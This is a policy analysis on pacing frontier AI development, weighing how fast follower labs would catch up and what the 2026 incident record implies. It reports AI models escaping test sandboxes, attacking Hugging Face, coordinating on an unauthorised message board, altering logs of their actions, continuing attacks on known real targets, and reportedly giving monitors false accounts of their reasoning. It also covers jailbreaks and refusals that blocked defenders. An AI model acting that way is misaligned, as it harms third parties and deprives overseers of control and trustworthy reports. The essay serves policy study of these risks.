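Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much such releases delay followers. Only selected partners could use the model, yet by Anthropic's own assessment, Z.ai came close to matching it at building exploits within five months. However, Z.ai had other strong models to study, because GPT-5.5, which was also good at hacking, became publicly available in April and Fable 5 in June.

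Better defences against distillation are more direct evidence, because they cut followers off from models that already exist. Z.ai planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. The Business Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that it missed this date partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.ai then aimed for the end of the year, but the chip rule threatened to push the release into 2027.

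On this account, losing access to leaders' outputs contributed to a delay of a month or two. That loss may not have been the main cause, because GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's existing model, and large training runs often take longer than planned. Z.ai also released a smaller improved model, GLM-5.4, that same month.

Faisal reports that Moonshot responded to the defences at OpenAI and Anthropic by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. So a few leaders that guard their models closely may achieve little if others don't. If Meta's models are among those being distilled, the leaders would also need at least one follower to cooperate.

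A pause in training would slow followers more than a pause in release. Leaders would stop making discoveries that require large training runs, so their staff would have fewer new discoveries to leak, and followers would have to find the next big method with much less computing power. Even then, the slowdown would probably be small until followers had used up the methods already published, and they might catch up before that.

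### How much followers would slow

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence. They describe Chinese followers like today's, and the catch-up times assume these followers are six months behind the level at which leaders stop.

| Where leaders stop | Plausible range of *s* | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| At their best public model | 0.75 to 1 | 6 to 8 months |
| At a better model that they have not released | 0.5 to 1 | 6 to 12 months |
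| At an unreleased model, with followers also cut off from overseas chips and leaders' outputs | 0.25 to 0.75 | 8 to 24 months |

The first row is based mainly on the steady progress of open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. The second row allows for a slower final stretch, and the third allows for Moonshot's expectations and the pace *2028* implies. None of this evidence supports the idea that followers would stop altogether. The claim that they would hardly slow at all is plausible as long as they keep their chips and have a good public model to learn from.

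The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot won't narrow these ranges by themselves, because chip controls and defences against distillation tightened at about the same time. Comparing those companies with ByteDance in 2027 would be more informative. Like them, ByteDance has trained on US chips in overseas data centres, but it has more data of its own and probably relies less on distillation. If all three slow equally on private tests, chips are the likelier cause, and *s* without chip controls is probably near 1. If Z.ai and Moonshot slow much more than ByteDance, followers like them depend heavily on leaders' models, and the lower values become more plausible.

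## The record of accidents, misuse and withheld models

Most of the serious AI accidents that became public in 2026 happened at leading companies, while they or their contractors were testing models with the usual safeguards switched off. If most problems arise with leaders' models, there is more reason to restrain leaders first, whatever followers do next. But leading companies also test and disclose more than many followers do, which may explain part of this pattern.

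### Accidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The tests ran on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the models got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network. They then attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in search of the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, both altered to refuse fewer hacking requests. OpenAI had never intended to release the research model and shut it down after the attack.

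About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to an investigation by the research institute METR described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Some tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

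The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and login credentials, but found no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, the security company. Claude's instructions wrongly said it had no internet access, so it mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 carried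 on after recognising that its target was real, whereas a newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

A misconfiguration at Irregular also gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from anything, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Since both cases involved the same contractor, they are not independent evidence of how often models misbehave.

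The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the rest. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in an incident it reported on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

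The newest reports concern unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced reportedly hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

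These sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check how the models behave, but neither company's published reply disputed the account. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### What the accidents imply about whom to bind

OpenAI's accident is good evidence for binding leaders first. The company's research model caused harm before any customer could use it, which is what the leaders-only argument predicts. The attack also involved hundreds of agents working for days, and a developer with little computing power would be less likely to run so many at once.

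A promise to withhold dangerous models from the public would have made no difference, however, because OpenAI never planned to release this one. The agents got out during a test meant to show what safeguards OpenAI's models needed. If OpenAI had not trained the research model, the main attacker would not have existed, but there would also have been no warning. Secure testing would have been a less drastic remedy. A month before the attack, Toner had suggested that models' safety should no longer be checked mainly at public release, as Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported.

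The accidents at Anthropic could happen more easily at a developer behind the frontier. Claude got into the three organisations through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic did not find that it had used complex flaws. By the UK institute's measure, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was already about as good at individual hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, the version before Opus 4.7. Anyone who gave GLM-5.2 an open-ended hacking exercise on a badly configured network might get the same result.

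Meta's case also shows that such accidents are not limited to developers at the frontier. The model involved was reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, the successor to the closed model that trailed the frontier by about two months in April.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's accidental attack a "warning shot" and predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable. A follower could then repeat the accident with less monitoring in place. Binding leaders first would give followers time to learn from what went wrong, but followers would still have to act on those lessons.

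### Who tests and who discloses

Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself but couldn't tell which model was behind it. Its disclosure of 16 July left open whether the attacker was using a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after its monitoring had raised an alarm. If the agents had been copies of an open-weight model on rented computers, perhaps nobody would have identified the model.

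The leading companies were slow to notice too. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company did not find out until late July. Neither of the two victims it managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris said she was surprised that these companies were not monitoring their models in real time.

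Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 similar tests would have an 81% chance of finding nothing. The real chance is probably higher, because four of the six runs involved the same exercise and the same victim. A small developer with no reported accidents may therefore be careful, may have run too few tests, or may never have checked its logs.

What becomes public depends on developers' choices as well as on testing. Meta confirmed its accident after the news site The Information reported it. In September, Anthropic did not give the UK institute its latest model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Employees of American companies also talk to American reporters, so a Chinese developer that could not contain a model would probably be less likely to appear in the US press.

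So the record shows that leaders' models can cause serious accidents before release. It is much weaker evidence that followers' models don't.

### The followers' safety practice

Most of the evidence against followers concerns missing precautions. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk".

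The difference is smaller than these results suggest. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, so its refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. Some closed models are also poorly protected. Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, each fell to universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of them, although the companies can still patch them.

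Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. In such a framework, a developer sets out the dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made these commitments, and both have revised them under pressure. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain abilities, but it softened that promise in February 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August as its Astra model approached the highest danger level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. A published framework may not bind a company, but it lets outsiders see when the company changes its commitments. Outsiders had no such promise to compare with Z.ai's conduct on GLM-5.2.

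Misuse of open-weight models is harder to document than missing precautions. A company that runs a closed model can search its usage logs for abuse and publish what it finds. Nobody has such logs for a downloaded model, so a count of known cases would make open-weight models look safer relative to closed ones than they are.

The loudest warnings about open-weight models also come from interested parties. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. According to The Next Web, Anthropic used to complain mainly that followers were stealing its intellectual property, but now objects mainly on safety grounds. That change could reflect new evidence, since open-weight models became much better at hacking during 2026, but it also suits Anthropic's business.

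In the July attack, an open-weight model helped the victim, Hugging Face, investigate. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code and the services couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept stolen credentials and the attackers' data in-house. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

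Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they are attacked, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Trusted access, in which a company lifts some restrictions for defenders it has vetted, could solve part of the problem. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this access after the attack. Earlier access would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. A small organisation might also be unable to complete vetting during an emergency.

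Hugging Face's defenders needed a model that could read attack records, and GLM-5.2 was good enough. This is a good reason to keep models like GLM-5.2 available, but a weaker reason to publish every stronger model. A capability threshold set above GLM-5.2 would still have allowed this defence.

### How long Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's abilities from others

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a leader holding back an ability until a follower caught up. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, mainly for defensive security work. OpenAI released its own restricted security model a week later.

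A small group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day it was announced, through an outside supplier's systems. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* says Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. A few intruders are still a much smaller danger than a public release.

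The date on which the restriction stopped working depends on what it was supposed to prevent:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | None |
| Later in April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | Less than 4 weeks |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public | 9 weeks |
| August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 4 to 5 months |
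| September | Only selected US organisations can use the newer Mythos 5.1 | About 5 months |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 gave the public strong hacking ability within nine weeks, but with safeguards and monitoring. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model that anyone credibly compared with Mythos Preview. If the restriction was meant to keep this level of ability from people no company supervises, it worked until August at the latest.

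Z.ai's own score is weak evidence for that date. The company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, and FoxxeLabs' *The Safety Paradox* gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview. These scores would put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead, but each company announced its own figure, and differences in test set-up could easily explain a gap of 1.4 points.

Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview is better evidence, because building them is the harder and more dangerous step. Epoch AI's independent index is broadly consistent with that finding, but Irregular's simulated attacks suggest a longer lag. The claim that the models match therefore holds reasonably well for building exploits, but probably not for carrying out a whole attack, where restricting Mythos Preview may have gained more than five months.

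Z.ai might have taken just as long if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. Other followers also kept publishing models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. Developers had probably begun work on the April models before Anthropic's announcement, so the restriction could hardly have prompted or delayed them. It could have affected later models, though their developers had other strong public models to learn from.

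The value of those months depends on what defenders did with them. In Commey's illustrative model, a four-month head start gives defenders only about an even chance of being ready in time.

### Shorter delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this assessment on test results from the previous few days and on expert opinion. The company slowed the release to add safety tests, and later that month it paused some of its work on models.

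OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. So OpenAI ended the delay because it judged its new protections sufficient, even though the suspected danger was real. At first, only a group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking functions.

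Competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI delayed Astra. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August. Willison (2026) noted that by the time OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were already available and scored higher on a general index from Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61, five points below Fable 5.1. The delay could have influenced when competitors released these models, but it is very unlikely to explain the models' abilities, since developing a major model takes much longer than four weeks.

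The episode also shows that a leader who slows down alone has to worry about other leaders before followers. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it kept to its safeguards. It was heavily using "Model 2" internally, a model stronger than its public ones that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). However, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused training in some environments to add monitoring and improve containment. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams.

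Anthropic's next delay postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

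This gives more protection against loss of control than a delayed release would, but it leaves Anthropic's competitors free to train. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 the same month, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amodei announced the delay only on 30 November, so these companies can't have been responding to it. If the delay affects followers, the effect should appear in 2027, when they would otherwise have had the next Claude model to study.

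Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, the newest one would be unavailable for this research about 12% of the time, and researchers could use the previous one in the meantime. The rule would do more to give staff time to examine the new model than to slow progress.

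Followers sometimes hold back too. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks for safety work. People who wanted an open-weight model for hacking could still use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they went without only GLM-5.3's improvements during the delay. Z.ai may have been following the leaders' example, since the delay came in the same summer as the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra. It may equally have been reacting to its own tests or to pressure from officials. Outside testers still found the published model's safeguards easy to bypass.

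## Forecasts and expert judgement on how much time restraint must buy

Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to give GLM-5.3 robust safeguards, though two weeks might be ample time to warn a company about a single software flaw. Whether followers trail by enough months likewise depends on what people need to finish before followers catch up.

Defenders also gain the time attackers need to put a new model to use. That may be less than a day for an attack on a browser, but someone making a pathogen would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work.

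### Repairing software

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people repair them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

About 4% of the flaws have a recorded fix. If maintainers made all of those fixes in the seven months after Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview, they completed about 31 a month. They would have to work about 20 times as fast to clear the backlog in eight months, or about nine times as fast to clear it in 18 months.

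These multiples probably exaggerate the problem. Maintainers may repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and they have had little time to fix the flaws reported recently. Many of the flaws may be hard to exploit. Maintainers can also use AI to write repairs, though someone still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else. But each fix leaves a patch gap until users install it.

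In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, which it calls "preparation time" for defenders. But the threat also grows in that time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity abilities at five months, so they would roughly triple in eight. If leaders stop training, defenders at least know what level of ability to prepare for until a follower passes it.

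A reasonable guess is that companies with paid security staff and automatic updates could repair the worst flaws in their major products in three to eight months. Repairing old hospital equipment and code that volunteers have abandoned could take years, and some of it will never be fixed. VulnCheck's totals don't separate these cases, so both estimates are judgements. Restraint can end before the last repair if defenders start with the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

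### Preparing for engineered diseases

Biological defence probably takes longer. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that capable models could help attackers quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He thinks defending against such viruses would take several years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccine development.

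Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. But making enough doses and vaccinating most of the world took much longer, so Amodei's estimate of several years is fair if the aim is to protect the public.

The comparison with COVID-19 may even be too optimistic for planning a stop, because work on that vaccine could begin only once scientists knew which virus to target. If leaders gained eight months before an attack with an unknown virus, the right vaccine might be no closer. Governments would have to use the time for general precautions, such as the DNA screening and protective equipment that Toner recommends. Those might also take years to complete, but even a partial stockpile would protect people much better than none.

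The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, shares the concern but does not estimate the time needed. Its report on slowing automated AI research says some fields may be "offense-dominant", meaning that defenders can't develop or deploy protection quickly enough. It cites models that have designed working viral genomes and beaten virologists on questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. But the trial with novices showed that models that do well on written questions may not give much practical help.

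The estimate of "several years" therefore rests mostly on one precedent, and Amodei himself wants testing before release to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. If his estimate is right, none of the measured lags is nearly long enough, so restraint would have to bind followers too.

### Learning to control very capable systems

Estimates differ most widely for alignment. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous AI. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

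This argument assumes that lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones, and that the remaining work is largely careful engineering. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the theory as "operational excellence" with moderate caution, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with current systems, but doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.

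The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks alignment research will take many years. Eli Lifland (2026), one of its members, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. His estimate allows for AI speeding up safety research, and he calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". In the group's recommended scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

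Some of this disagreement is about how much remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an illustrative 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed. It puts the chance at about 40% if the US regulates well but stays ahead of China, which the group thinks would allow about a year of delay. The group therefore also expects a year to reduce the risk greatly, but 40% is still far above the "very small" risk that Amodei, in his second essay, thinks the right choices can achieve.

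A short calculation shows how a year can help so much and still fall so far short. If a hazard *H* accumulates over the whole period of development, the chance of disaster is

1 − e^(−*H*).

A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39 and a 40% chance to 0.51, so the year divides the hazard by about 2.7. If every further year did the same, two years in total would leave a 17% chance of disaster, and getting down to 1% would take about five. If the chance started at 25%, two years would leave about 4%. Research is unlikely to progress this regularly, but the example shows why people who agree about the value of the next year may disagree about how many years are enough.

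Extra safety research might replace some of the time that restraint would otherwise have to buy. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with, without changing when new capabilities arrive. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

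If Gan is right, leaders could become considerably safer without letting followers narrow the gap. But the result provides little evidence about a delay of many years, because the regulator in the model limits how long any capability can be postponed. A 51% or 14% chance of catastrophe is still enormous.

Another approach is to set a condition for ending the pause instead of a date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This avoids guessing how long the research will take, but nobody can then promise that followers will still be behind when it is finished.

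### How much time the US lead provides

The AI Futures Project estimates that US developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. Because Chinese developers rely on distillation and American algorithms, it expects them to take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Under the catch-up formula, a year implies that they would keep between a third and two thirds of their pace. The evidence on followers' independence suggests they might keep more than that, and so catch up somewhat sooner than a year.

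Amodei wants at least a year, but the AI Futures Project thinks the US can gain at most about a year without an international agreement. The group expects an agreement could provide years or even decades, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

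Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that counting months understates the US advantage, because what matters is computing power, and the US has about nine times as much as China. One leading US company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. The US could therefore use up some of its lead on safety, then match China's pace with a fraction of its own computing power.

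This is a good reply to the fear of losing the race, but it doesn't give defenders or alignment researchers unlimited time. Once the lead is gone, the pace of Chinese development determines when dangerous abilities arrive. Extra computing power would help with safety research in the meantime, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model that helps with attacks.

Theft could end the lead much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model's weights too. Parrack therefore counts better security among the main benefits of slowing down.

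### What a waiting period would gain

Amodei's proposed waiting period would keep developers from using a much stronger new model in AI research for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect using the AI Futures Model, which predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones.

The model is built around "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms using it. An early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire its human programmers to do so. The effective compute needed to reach it is uncertain. The modellers originally inferred it from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation.

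In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The speed-up estimates extrapolate the speed-up multiple minus one. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that quantity is 0.5, and two doublings raise it to 2, which means programmers work three times as fast.

The rest of the model is a feedback loop. Better AI speeds up research, research raises effective compute, and that produces better AI. Under a waiting period, researchers have to use slightly older models, which slows the loop. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model to find the effect on superintelligence. These are the predicted delays:

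| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only a little worse. It grows at later milestones because each delayed generation of AI starts helping with the next one later. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect by this measure. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous abilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

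Gould and Bostock point out that none of these delays comes close to Amodei's extra year or two. A regulator could lengthen the wait under his proposal, and the AI Futures Project had earlier suggested about nine months. Limiting computing power might also produce a longer delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that letting companies spend only 15% of their computing power on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They think this would most likely still not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the cap, for an immediate slowdown, with the wait, for a lasting one.

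The predicted delays apply to developers that comply with the rule and don't indicate when a follower outside it would reach the same milestones. The group's estimate that China needs a year to catch up is a separate judgement. If a follower four months behind ignored a 60–90 day wait and kept its pace, the leaders' lead would be almost or entirely gone by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. A follower eight months behind would still trail by three to four and a half months. A longer wait would use up more of the lead, so for the leaders to stay ahead, the follower would have to be slower or also bound by the rule.

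### How far to trust the model

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock's results look similar, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they can't confirm it.

The model's own record is a reason for caution. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. By November 2026, progress was faster than expected. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

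Lifland and colleagues calculate that this means AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They could not confidently explain why the model was wrong. They now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

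METR's estimate is itself open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have expanded its computing power for research as AI made its researchers more productive. The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

Doubling only the labour then speeds up progress by about 46%, while doubling computing power as well doubles the rate of progress. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, keeping new models out of research would slow progress less than Lifland predicts, and restricting computing power would be more effective.

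A 60–90 day wait probably gains months rather than years, because research can continue with older models. The exact number of months is much less certain.

### Doubts about slowing down at all

The Institute for Progress examined three claims behind the 2026 employees' letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. It found evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but less evidence about how much automation would accelerate AI. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend, whereas Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August. The institute also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, five years later than the AI Futures Project now considers likely.

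The Institute for Progress considers loss of control and attacks that outpace defences plausible but hard to measure. It mainly doubts the remedy, because a slowdown could postpone medical treatments and economic growth, and "pacing" is vague enough to cover very different policies. Fist and colleagues, summarising the same work, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the disadvantages, especially if governments regulate badly. They also warn that pacing could turn into a complete pause without better ways to check what companies and countries are doing. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for such checks.

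The institute would therefore decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and act only if developers cross those thresholds. Companies would then move staff and computing power into safety research, defence or serving customers. The institute doesn't say how many months this should last. It recommends tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, which would lengthen the US lead, and stronger cybersecurity and biosecurity, which would reduce the time that society needs. These measures are worth taking even if AI research turns out to be hard to automate.

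The table compares the time needed for each purpose with three possible catch-up times. The software estimates are judgements based on VulnCheck's count.

| Purpose | Time needed | Are 4 months enough? | Are 8 months enough? | Are 18 months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the worst flaws in major, well-staffed software | 3 to 8 months | Perhaps | Probably | Yes |
| Repair nearly all the flaws in Anthropic's ledger | Well over 18 months at the recent rate | No | No | Only if repairs become about nine times as fast |
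| Protect the public from an engineered virus | Several years (Amodei, in the Anthropic statement) | No | No | No, but stockpiles and DNA screening could reduce the harm |
| Greatly reduce the risk of losing control | 1 to 2 years (Amodei) | No | No | Probably, if Amodei is right |
| Know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI | Many years (Lifland) | No | No | No |

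## Whom existing and proposed commitments bind

Nearly every current text binds only leading developers or US companies, and the exceptions are proposals that no government has adopted. A lead of four to eight months is too short for most of the work that restraint should allow time for, which seems like a reason to bind followers too. Their omission is only weak evidence that binding leaders is enough, because drafters write what they think others will sign.

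### Commitments that start with the leaders

The July 2026 employees' letter called for "an international effort" but set no limits itself. The AI Futures Project takes "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Despite the word "frontier", such a rule would also apply to a developer behind the frontier once it reached that level.

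In September, Amodei proposed three steps that would gradually include more parties. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Last, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Chinese developers behind the frontier would be included only at this step, although Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

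Amodei's five principles of November outline US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on automated AI research, and pacing the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the principles would apply to all frontier AI companies and that they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The plan is to bind American developers through this legislation and slow down Chinese ones mainly by other means. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips that Amodei supports. Amodei also welcomes a new US–China hotline for reporting incidents.

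OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If so, a developer behind the frontier that improved its model mainly through reinforcement learning might also stay under the limit while the model became much more dangerous.

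### A US framework that leaves out open-weight models

The US government's voluntary framework for testing models before release has a much narrower scope. Officials finished it by 1 August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know what it contains only from people who attended the briefings.

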